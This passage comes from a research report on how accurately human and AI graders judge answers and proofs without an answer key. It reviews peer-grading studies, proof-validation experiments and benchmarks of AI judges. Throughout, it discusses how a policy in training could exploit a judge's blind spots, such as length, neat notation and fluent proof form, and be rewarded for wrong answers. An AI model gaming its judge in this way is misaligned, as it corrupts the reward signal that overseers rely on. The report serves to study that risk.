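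Adding graders can make peer grades less accurate. Tong, Schunn and Wang (2023), in *Why increasing the number of raters only helps sometimes*, had 181 master's students in China grade each other's English dictations, spoken imitations and essays, and varied the number of pieces each student graded from three to nine. On essays, the hardest task to grade, the panel's reliability rose from fair with three or four graders to almost perfect with eight or nine, but its agreement with the instructor fell. Having more graders per essay also meant that each student had more essays to grade, so the overloaded students probably skimmed. Tong and colleagues suggest that the students then agreed with each other because they all noticed the same obvious problems and missed the subtle ones, though they did not test this. An AI judge does not tire in this way, but the result is still a good reason not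 to treat agreement among graders as evidence that they are right.

### Comparing calculus answers without criteria

Rubrics and training could explain much of the success of student graders. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) removed both. First-year mathematics students had 15 minutes and one side of paper to describe a function of two variables in terms of limits, continuity and partial derivatives. They then compared pairs of their classmates' answers online and chose the one they thought showed better conceptual understanding. They had no marking scheme and saw only a short demonstration of the website.

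Two other groups judged the same 168 answers. The experts were mathematics lecturers and postgraduates. The novices were nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus and who prepared by ranking three sample answers. Jones and Alcock turned each group's choices into a ranking by giving every answer a number such that the probability of answer A beating answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

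where a and b are the two answers' numbers. Each ranking rested on 1,217 comparisons, so a typical answer took part in about 14.

The rankings of two separate panels of experts correlated at 0.86. The students' ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.77, which is above the average in the meta-analyses. Surprisingly, the novices' ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.64, even though the novices could not follow the mathematics.

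Jones and Alcock suspected that the novices were judging presentation. They ranked the scanned answers by file size, as a crude measure of length, and this ranking correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' and the novices' rankings. In interviews, novices explained their choices only by presentation. One preferred an answer for its clear diagrams and structure but admitted to not really understanding the maths. Experts mentioned both presentation and whether the claims were true.

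File size can't fully explain the agreement between the two rankings. If it were all they had in common, they would correlate at about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20, not 0.64. File size is a poor measure of length, and the novices may also have used neatness, layout and diagrams, which Jones and Alcock did not measure. Whatever cues they used worked because students who understood the function also tended to write fuller and tidier answers.

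The experts' ranking decided the students' grades in the study, so no one gained by writing answers that would appeal to a novice. The novices' 0.64 therefore measures how well presentation predicted understanding when students had no reason to exploit that link. Classmates' grades did count on Coursera, but a student there submitted at most five assignments and waited days for each result. A policy in training, by contrast, gets thousands of rounds of feedback from the same judge. If longer answers with clearer diagrams score higher, it can learn to produce them without learning any calculus.

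The novices were also the most self-consistent group. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, their ranking scored 0.97, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the two expert panels and 0.86 and 0.73 for two panels of students. This may be because surface features are easier to agree about than mathematics.

The students, by contrast, knew enough to hold wrong beliefs. For any positive x, the function jumps from x² to −x as y drops below zero, so it is not continuous everywhere. One student reported that at least half of the answers he or she had read claimed that it was, and worried that the people who wrote them would mark a correct answer wrong. The overall correlation of 0.77 does not rule this out, because students with that belief could still rank most pairs correctly on other grounds. One student also told a tutor of deliberately choosing the poorer answer each time. Students preferred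 their own work in all 29 cases where the software showed it to them, and Jones and Alcock removed these judgments before the analysis.

### Whether poor graders know that they are poor

If weak graders knew their limits, they could abstain, or a developer could give their verdicts less weight. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that doing a task well takes the same knowledge as recognizing when someone has done it well. Their work is best known for its findings on self-assessment, but in Study 3 they also had people grade others.

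Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question test of English grammar. Several weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter came back, and each estimated how many answers were right on each of five other participants' tests. The correlation between a grader's estimates and the true scores averaged 0.66 in the top group and 0.37 in the bottom group. The top group's estimates were off by about 1.8 questions per test, and the bottom group's by about 3.5.

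The graders then saw their own tests again. Those in the top group raised their estimates of how they ranked after noticing that others did worse. Those in the bottom group had scored around the 10th percentile but placed themselves at the 61st, and they did not lower their estimates after reading better answers.

Critics have attacked the claims about self-assessment on statistical grounds. People know their own scores only roughly, so their guesses cluster around a middling value. The lowest scorers therefore guess too high and the highest too low, even if all of them have equally little insight. In Kruger and Dunning's logic study, according to Scientific American, the bottom quarter got about 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter about 17, and both groups guessed about 14.

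Kruger and Dunning had anticipated the objection. They replied that regression to the mean should produce errors of equal size at both ends, whereas the bottom quarter in the logic study overestimated its percentile by 50 points and the top quarter underestimated its own by 18. This reply is weaker than it looks, because most people rate themselves above average, which enlarges the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. Measured in questions, the errors were much closer, at 4.6 for the bottom quarter and 2.9 for the top. Their better answer was a fourth study, in which they taught some participants logic after the test. The training helped participants recognize their limitations, and regression to the mean does not predict that later teaching would change how people judge a test they have already taken.

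The dispute largely doesn't affect the grading result, because that result compares people's estimates of other people's test scores with the known scores. If anything, selecting the groups by a noisy test would make the real difference in skill between them smaller than it appeared. But the study was small, with 36 graders and five tests each, and its result only just reached statistical significance. Piech and colleagues' far larger dataset mostly supports it. Students with better grades on an assignment were generally more reliable graders of it, although the very best were slightly less accurate than those just below them.

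Lack of self-insight may not be necessary to explain the grammar result. A person who grades a multiple-choice test without a key has to use her own answers as the key. The bottom group had answered only 9.2 of the 20 questions correctly, so even careful graders in that group would have marked many right answers wrong and accepted any wrong answer that matched their own.

Some students also put too little effort into grading. On Coursera, Piech and colleagues found that students who rushed were unreliable and slightly generous, and that graders were most consistent when they spent about 20 minutes on an assignment. Rewarding graders for honest reports might slow down those who rush, but it would not help those who lack the knowledge they need to grade, such as grammar.

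## Experiments on people judging arguments they cannot check

It is easier to measure how often a weak grader accepts something false with mathematical proofs than with essays, because proofs leave less room for reasonable disagreement. Every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps or known facts, and one bad step can make the whole proof invalid. Researchers can therefore measure the false-positive rate directly by showing people proofs with known flaws and counting how many they accept.

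Graders also cannot judge a proof by comparing their own answer with the submitted one, as they do in commit-first grading, because the theorem gives the conclusion in advance. In the next two experiments, every theorem was true but some of the arguments were bad, so the graders had to judge the reasoning itself.

### Eight students and four arguments

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The theorem was that if the square of a positive whole number n is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3 too. Each student first tried to prove it, and two succeeded. They then read four arguments that earlier students had handed in for a take-home test:

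- The odd-and-even argument treats odd and even numbers separately, uses the letter n for several different things, and never properly derives its conclusion.
- The argument by contradiction supposes that n is not a multiple of 3 and shows that n² then isn't one either. Selden and Selden count it as a valid proof, though a clumsy one.
- The argument with a gap writes n² = 3x, rewrites this as n × n = 3x, and announces without a reason that 3 divides n.
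- The reversed argument assumes in its second line that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is one. That is the converse of the theorem.

The students could say "unsure" at first, but had to commit themselves after rereading all four.

| | Accepted at first | Unsure at first | Rejected at first | Accepted at the end | Rejected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid argument (8 verdicts) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
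| Flawed arguments (24 verdicts) | 8 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 18 |

Of the 23 definite verdicts people gave at first, 15 were correct. Selden and Selden describe the first verdicts as no better than chance because only 46% were correct, but that seems too harsh, since it counts every "unsure" as a mistake.

By the end, 81% of the verdicts were correct, though someone who rejected all four arguments would have scored 75%. Most of the improvement came from students who were unsure at first and then decided correctly. Wrong acceptances fell only from eight to six, or from 33% to 25% of the verdicts on flawed arguments. The number of students who accepted the reversed argument fell from four to one, but it stayed at three for the odd-and-even argument and rose from one to two for the argument with a gap.

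This modest improvement can't be attributed to extra time alone, because the interviewer, who was also the students' teacher, answered their questions and prompted them to look again, though without ever telling them whether an argument was a proof. Extra time was not enough for one student, who spent 15 minutes on the odd-and-even argument and then accepted it.

### What the students noticed

That student at first objected that the argument contained the equation n² = 9n², which he said made no sense. The interviewer suggested that the author might have meant n² = 9m². The student agreed, kept reading, and eventually called the argument a proof once its variables were renamed, although it was still invalid.

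The untidy notation seems to have been his only defense against the argument, and a policy in training could learn to tidy its notation.

Most of the errors the students found were of this local kind. Five of the eight commented on notation slips in the odd-and-even argument, while only two noticed that its odd case did not establish divisibility by 3. Some students also gave weight to mistakes in passages the argument did not need.

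Only two students pointed out that the reversed argument proved the converse, and they were the same two who had proved the theorem beforehand. Two people are too few to settle anything, but one would expect this result if solving a problem first makes a grader better at checking other people's solutions. Solving it first can also mislead a grader. One of the two had made a misstep in her first attempt at a proof, and she later mistakenly saw the same misstep in the odd-and-even argument.

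Many of the students seem to have relied on a feeling that an argument made sense. The one student who still accepted the reversed argument at the end said it was the easiest for her to understand. Selden and Selden suspect that this feeling is useful to mathematicians, who have learned to make correctness part of it. These students had seen proofs mainly in lectures and textbooks, where they could safely assume that a proof was correct and that any difficulty following it was their own.

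The students said that they went through a proof slowly, step by step, and several said that they would try an example, but few did so. Asking them how they checked would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Selden and Selden recommend teaching students to look at the framework of a proof, meaning how its beginning and end relate to the theorem. A grader can do this without a deep understanding of the subject. This check would catch the reversed argument, which concludes that m is a multiple of 3 when the theorem is about n, but it would miss the argument with a gap, because that argument begins and ends as a proof of the theorem should.

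### Students and mathematicians on the same proofs

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. They added two harder ones, presented as submissions to a popular mathematics journal. One derives the integral of 1/x. The other is a supposed proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relies on the false claim that any number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 21 is a counterexample, because it leaves a remainder of 1 but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave 3.

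Everyone worked alone, for as long as they liked, and had to call each argument valid or invalid.

| Argument | Accepted by mathematicians | Accepted by students |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and even (clearly flawed) | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| By contradiction | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| With a gap | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Reversed (clearly flawed) | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
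| Infinitely many primes (clearly flawed) | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

The mathematicians accepted none of the three clearly flawed arguments in 36 verdicts, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 verdicts (52%). These students had done well in mathematics at school and had completed two semesters of proof-based courses. If the argument by contradiction counts as valid, the students' TPR was 61% and their J was about 0.09, but this J is rough because it rests on a single valid argument.

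The results for individual arguments are more worrying than the average. The students accepted the reversed argument exactly as often as the one by contradiction. A policy trained on their judgments would get the same reward, on average, for proving the converse of the theorem as for proving the theorem itself.

The argument with a gap was the only one that mathematicians accepted at a higher rate than students, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps mathematicians, who know that a prime that divides n × n must divide n, filled in the missing step without noticing that the author had left it out, while students who didn't know this fact could see only that something was missing. If so, expertise can make a grader more lenient toward an incomplete argument.

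Cameras in the computer screen recorded where each person looked. The students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in total time, so the students did not fail simply because they rushed. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between them, which carry most of the logic. Formulas took up 55% of the students' time and 45% of the mathematicians'.

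The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often. Inglis and Alcock interpret this as a search for warrants, the usually unstated reasons one line follows from another. Eye movements can't show what someone is thinking, but the pattern fits the verdicts. Each formula in the reversed argument is correct given the line before it, except where the argument assumes what it should prove, so a reader who mainly checks the algebra would find few errors.

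Experts can also misdescribe how they check proofs. In Weber's (2008) interviews, some mathematicians said they first skimmed a proof for its overall structure. But on average, the mathematicians at Loughborough did not look at the last line until half of their reading time had passed. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that Weber's interviewees may have been describing how they read a proof to understand it rather than to check it.

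### Bad steps and bad kinds of argument

Students are much better at rejecting an argument of the wrong kind. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos) describes a 2010 study in which Weber showed 28 mathematics majors an argument that just checked a claim on some examples. Only two accepted it as a proof, and 26 explained their verdicts by citing the limits of such evidence.

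They were right to be wary. The expression 1141n² + 1 is not a perfect square for any natural number n up to about 10²⁵, but it is for some larger values of n, which nobody would find by testing ordinary numbers.

Inglis and Alcock report that many of these students in the same study accepted invalid arguments that had the form of a deduction. The students had learned what a proof looks like and could reject arguments that did not look like one. This is useful for filtering out careless work, but it offers little protection against a policy that always writes in the form of a proof.

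Even a grader who correctly rejects an argument may not have found the error. Weber cites an earlier study, Alcock and Weber (2005), in which 6 of 13 students rejected a flawed proof but only 2 did so for a sound reason. An agreement score would count all six as correct. The other four might well have accepted the same error in a proof without whatever put them off.

### When experts disagree

Mathematicians split almost evenly over both the argument by contradiction and the integral of 1/x. Some of the disagreement was about style. One mathematician rejected the argument by contradiction because it had most of the ingredients of a proof in the wrong order. Others had mathematical objections to the integral, for example that the author never defines the logarithm or the exponential function, and that the argument might be circular under some definitions.

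The mathematicians may have disagreed because some overlooked a problem that others saw, or because they saw the same thing and applied different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who accepted it were then shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. Someone who had merely missed a mistake would probably change their mind when shown it, so different standards are the better explanation here.

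Disagreement between experts makes it harder to measure how accurate any weaker grader is. If two experts disagree about an argument, whether a student was right to accept it depends on which expert is used as the reference. A policy trained on both experts' verdicts would receive a mixed signal about how much detail a proof needs.

The disagreement has limits. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians evaluate five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed that the typical proofs were valid. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might see them differently. This is good evidence that experts accept sound proofs of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence of how reliably they catch unsound ones. The 36 correct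 rejections at Loughborough are more relevant to that question.

### Liking, believing and missing errors

A polished presentation can make a grader like an argument more, make her more confident that it is right, or make her overlook an error that she would have caught in a clumsier version. Misplaced confidence and overlooked errors directly raise the false-positive rate, whereas liking the argument raises it only if she lets that influence her verdict.

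Researchers can easily confuse these effects because people understand questions about them differently. In *How persuaded are you?*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2008) identify at least five ways to interpret the question of how persuasive an argument is. A high rating might therefore express admiration, belief in the conclusion, or a judgment that the proof is valid.

Inglis and Alcock cite a study by Healy and Hoyles (2000) in which school students expected algebraic arguments to get the best mark from a teacher, even when the algebra was nonsense. This shows that the students had learned to associate symbols with approval, but not that they found the arguments convincing themselves.

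To isolate the effect of presentation on belief, an experimenter has to keep the argument fixed and change something irrelevant to its validity. In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) varied whether they named the argument's author. They asked 190 research mathematicians to rate the persuasiveness of the same informal argument from 0 to 100, and told a randomly chosen half that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous mathematician. That half's ratings were on average more than 17 points higher than the other half's, and a later study replicated the difference.

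If a grader accepts everything above a certain score, an extra 17 points will raise some arguments above that score. But the effect disappeared when the mathematicians rated deductive proofs. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that authority influences students and researchers only when they are already uncertain about an argument. Weber and colleagues add that the proofs may have been too easy to leave much uncertainty. On either view, irrelevant cues should most influence graders who can't check the argument themselves.

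Confidence in an author can also change how someone checks a proof. One mathematician told Weber about assuming that the steps were correct, and working hard to justify each one, when a mathematician friend was fairly sure of a proof. The same mathematician was less inclined to work through anything that looked odd in a student's proof. Six of the eight mathematicians in those interviews said that the author would influence how they read. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* tested this with nine mathematicians, who read six arguments that supposedly came from either colleagues or undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments varied with the supposed author.

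It is often reasonable to take the author into account. Good mathematicians make fewer mistakes, and a reader's approval of an argument is stronger evidence that it is correct when the author is usually right. Mathematics would also be impossible if everyone had to check everything. Weber and colleagues mention the classification of finite simple groups, whose full proof would run to an estimated 10,000 pages or more. Few mathematicians have read all of it. Of 118 research mathematicians surveyed, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because an academic journal had published it.

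Referees are in a different position, because others rely on them to check proofs. Of 54 mathematicians who had refereed, 39% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a submitted proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed. These answers are self-reported habits and don't show how many errors the referees missed. They suggest that some people who could check an argument rely partly on their trust in its source.

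### What expertise can and cannot fix

Of the possible remedies, expertise has the best support in these experiments. Less expert participants accepted clearly flawed proofs 52% of the time and experts never did, but the experiments compared different people rather than teaching anyone. Support for extra time is weaker. Selden and Selden's students improved with time and prompting together, while the Loughborough students had as much time as they wanted and still did badly. None of these experiments tested incentives. The Loughborough participants each received £8 for taking part, and a reward for correct verdicts might have made some of them more careful.

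The mathematicians' perfect record also came from short proofs with clear mistakes, which any of them could check in full. When an argument is long and unfamiliar enough, experts are in the same position as non-experts. Weber and colleagues give the example of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Several months after Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of it, other mathematicians had still not verified it. One commentator wrote that without Mochizuki's strong record, mathematicians might have dismissed such a peculiar proof as the work of a crank.

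Proofs by AI models make this situation more common. In *AI in math* (Vels, 2026), the mathematician Jim Portegies warns that an AI-written proof can look flawless and still be wrong. This is an expert's warning, not a measurement. The student proofs in the experiments, by contrast, had muddled letters and missing steps, which gave even a weak reader some reason for suspicion. A policy that writes fluently removes these signs, but not necessarily the errors behind them.

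One response is to use many experts. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that thirty mathematicians met at Harvard University to grade AI solutions to ten difficult problems for the First Proof project. Across four AI systems, solutions to seven of the ten problems passed. The project had three mathematicians for every problem, and no one could give that much attention to the many thousands of answers in a training run. Measuring such a panel's false-positive rate would take still more work, because someone would have to slip in convincing proofs with errors known to the organizers.

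## Benchmark tests of AI judges without an answer key

An AI judge costs far less than a panel of mathematicians. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models each graded 435 proofs of competition problems without a marking scheme. The grading cost $2.74 in total, or about a fifth of a cent per verdict.

Benchmarks that hide the answer key from an AI judge test how accurate its verdicts are without one. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Labels* that judges did poorly on JudgeBench (2024), an early benchmark of this kind that asked them to pick the correct response out of two. Their study tests one likely reason, that a judge may only be able to grade questions it could have answered.

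### Grading questions the judge gets wrong

Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions for the study, and Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response against the correct solution and failed it if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues left out the responses on which the markers reached no clear consensus, about 14% of the total.

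Five of the six models then served as judges. Since each had also answered the questions, its verdicts could be split by whether its own answer had been right. The measure of agreement with the experts is Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Like J, it is 0 for a judge that gives every answer the same verdict, even on a lopsided set like the 435 proofs, of which experts passed only 21.6%.

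The table shows κ for judges that graded one response at a time.

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Expert's reference, judge had answered correctly | Expert's reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
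| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did badly on the questions it had got wrong. When GPT-4o could see the answer, it reached a κ of 0.81 on the questions it had failed (last column). This is good evidence against two other explanations for the low scores: that responses to these questions are harder for anyone to mark, and that so few of them are correct that κ becomes unstable.

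Knowing the answer was not enough for reliable grading, though. GPT-4o scored 0.46, well below 1, on questions it had answered correctly, and Yi 1.5 34B was hardly better on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't. All the judges were allowed to reason before giving a verdict, and each verdict was the majority of five attempts.

The judges also had a higher false-positive rate (FPR) on their own responses than on other models' responses, as one would expect if models repeat the mistakes they made when answering as they grade.

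Krumdick and colleagues also gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, which resembles commit-first grading. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct one of two responses, having its own answer raised its κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. The effects on grading single responses were smaller and went in both directions.

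### Right, wrong and incomplete references

Krumdick and colleagues tested what makes a reference useful by varying it on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across all five judges, κ was 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with one written by an expert. A GPT-4o answer that people had checked did nearly as well, at 0.61. A reference from an unrelated question made little difference (0.50), while an expert's reference with an error edited into it lowered κ to 0.21.

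A slightly wrong reference is therefore worse than none. It mainly made judges reject correct answers, although they sometimes identified the error and overruled the reference. Wrong references are also easy to find. GPT-4 wrote the references supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

A reference can also be correct but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied factual questions whose answer keys list a few acceptable answers. On 141 answers that people had labeled, exact text matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. AI judges that saw only the same lists were also somewhat too strict. On another 26 answers, which the key marked wrong but people found to be correct, these judges gave average scores between 0.29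 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw facts retrieved from outside sources gave between 0.65 and 0.78.

Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts answers matching the reference and otherwise uses facts from Wikipedia. It retrieves those facts using the question alone, so a persuasive answer cannot influence which evidence it retrieves. In a test on new answers, correct answers lost 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.20 under the best judge that had only the references. But the average score for wrong answers rose from 0.03 to 0.07. The change still looks worthwhile for training, because the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers grew from about 0.78 to 0.85.

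### Harder problems and stronger writers

Krumdick and colleagues compared questions that a judge could answer with questions it could not. This comparison mixes the difficulty of the problem with the capabilities of the judge and of the model that wrote the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated these three factors in *Variation in Verification*.

The study used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Fifteen models each wrote 64 answers to every problem. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across the models. All 15 models then judged answers without a reference answer. Each judge graded eight of each model's answers to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible, and wrote out its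 reasoning before each verdict.

Problem difficulty mostly affected how judges graded correct answers. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers that judges accepted, rose steadily as problems got easier, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues think this is because judges tend to work out their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems that solution is often wrong. In a sample of wrongly rejected answers to hard problems, 39.1% of the judges' explanations contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

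The writer's ability mostly affected how judges graded wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B had an FPR of 0.32 when grading mathematics by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 when grading mathematics by the more capable Qwen3-32B. This is the rise that Gupta and Joshi cite. Zhou and colleagues compared wrong answers only on problems that every writer had failed at least once, so the difference is not simply that strong models fail on harder problems. The judge and the stronger writer are both Qwen models, which may have exaggerated this jump, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

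Weak models tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model might miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors in wrong answers, it found fewer in those written by more capable models.

Training is meant to make the policy more capable, so if the results for different models carry over to one model as it improves, a fixed judge will catch fewer of its errors over time. This could happen even if training never rewarded persuasion, because a policy trained on a perfect answer key would also make subtler errors as it improved. A rising FPR therefore does not prove that the policy has learned to exploit its judge.

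Suppose a judge has a constant TPR of 0.95, but its FPR rises from 0.32 to 0.83 while the policy's accuracy improves from 30% to 80%. At the start, 56% of the accepted answers are correct, far more than the policy's 30%. At the end, 82% are correct, barely more than the policy's 80%, and J has fallen from 0.63 to 0.12. The judge-truth gap would not reveal this decline, because it shrinks from 21 points to 13 as the policy gives fewer wrong answers.

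Artificial errors can make a judge look safer than it is because they may be easier to spot than a capable model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grading model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2% of synthetically corrupted answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. By contrast, another AI grader, tested on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH-500, accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones.

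### What a more capable judge adds

Averaged over all problems, the models that were better at solving were also better at grading, as Krumdick and colleagues' results would suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship depends on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, grading ability rose almost linearly with solving ability. On easy problems, it rose slowly until a model could solve about 90% of them, after which small gains in solving came with large gains in grading.

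On hard problems, more capable judges were barely better. In mathematics, their balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of wrong answers caught) levelled off at about 0.65. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so theirs was about 0.3. On hard problems about reasoning from texts, judges did worse than chance.

Zhou and colleagues also used judges to filter answers, keeping only the ones the judge accepted. Neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped much on very easy problems, on very hard ones, or when the answers came from a strong model, and GPT-4o had little advantage in these cases. A developer who wants to train a leading model on problems at the edge of its ability faces two of these conditions, very hard problems and answers from a strong model.

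Letting a judge reason before it answers can matter as much as its size. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, with and without reasoning first. On reasoning questions, the 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly 77% of the time without reasoning and 96% with it, using about two and a half times the computation. Giving the same judge a reference answer written by a stronger model raised its accuracy to only 86%. These results suggest that the computation saved by the one-word verdict on the pictures problem was not worth the likely loss of accuracy. However, the smallest model stayed below 50% on the difficult chat questions even with reasoning.

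Reasoning helps less when there is little to work out. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested Astra, one of the leading models of late 2026, on judging whether retrieved documents supported a claim. At low reasoning effort, Astra passed 14.1% of unsupported claims and had a balanced accuracy of 73.8%. At high effort, the figures were 13.1% and 74.1%. Since Astra passed few unsupported claims, its low balanced accuracy probably came mostly from rejecting supported ones. The test covers a single model family, and checking a claim against a document differs from checking a derivation, but the results are a reason not to assume that the newest models grade reliably.

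### Written proofs

A judge can grade most of the problems so far by comparing final answers, but it can't grade a proof that way. Even a correct final answer may rest on invalid reasoning. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* that requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer cut the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

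The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen people who had competed at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked each proof correct or incorrect, and 43% were correct. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, so almost all were presented as finished proofs.

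Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives a p of about 5%. That is probably optimistic. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and an error that is easy to overlook will sometimes escape both graders and count as agreement.

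On 292 held-out proofs, GPT-5, the best AI judge, agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it took the majority of five verdicts. A perfect judge would agree only about 95% of the time with people who err 5% of the time, so 89.3% implies that GPT-5 was wrong on roughly 6% of the proofs, assuming its errors were unrelated to theirs. Older models without extended reasoning did far worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61%, below the 64% that a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of them were correct.

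Overall accuracy does not show how many wrong proofs a judge would reward. GPT-5's false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if it never accepted a proof that people had rejected, to 17%, if all its disagreements with people were of that kind. Dekoninck and colleagues also had four models each judge its own proofs, and three were less accurate on those than on other models' proofs. o3's accuracy on its own proofs was 76.9%.

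Seeing the official solution barely helped the judges. GPT-5's accuracy was 89.3% without it and 89.0% with it, and no judge gained more than five points. References had a large effect in finance, where a judge could compare one result with another. But a proof can be valid without resembling the official one, so the judge still has to check each step. Some judges may also have known the official solutions already, since many are public.

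By 2026, even cheap judges did reasonably well. The three inexpensive models in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* had κ values between 0.61 and 0.73 on the 435 proofs, and almost the same range on a second benchmark. Because so few proofs passed, these values correspond to agreement with the experts on about nine proofs in ten. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a pass rate 3 to 7 percentage points lower than the experts' for every model whose work it graded. A slightly strict judge is better than a lenient one here. However, these proofs came from models at least a year older than the judge, and a policy in training would be a more demanding test, for the reasons Zhou and colleagues found.

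Many researchers still don't trust AI judges with difficult proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) notes that they continue to rely on human experts, even though this limits how much they can grade.

### Finding an error and rewarding the answer anyway

Awarding partial credit is a different problem, which Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied in *RealMath-Eval*. They had four leading models grade 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams. Unlike the judges in most of these tests, the models had both a reference solution and a marking scheme. The control was 224 answers to the same 14 problems, written by smaller models told to act as students.

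| Judge | Exact score on students' answers | Exact score on models' answers | Off by 2 or more points on students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% |

A second human grader matched the score exactly on 82% of a sample of 50 students' answers and was never off by 2 points or more, even though exact agreement is a strict test on a scale of up to 14 points.

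In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, which is twice the correct value, so all the later work concerned the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro called the substitution a major error but awarded 11 points because the later steps followed sensibly from it. It also noted that the wrong function had the right minimum only by coincidence. In another case, a student found the correct area of a triangle but left out much of the required argument. Gemini treated the missing algebra as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9.

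These failures don't clearly match either kind of grader described at the start of the report. The judge in the trigonometry case checked the answer and found the mistake, but misjudged how many points to deduct for it. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least 2 points. The largest group, 26 answers, involved disagreement over the severity of an error. When the judge was told to verify the work first, the rate of large disagreements rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

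When used to train a policy, such a judge rewards plausible reasoning that reaches a wrong answer almost as much as a correct solution. GRPO cancels out score inflation that applies equally to every answer, but not inflation that favors one kind of error.

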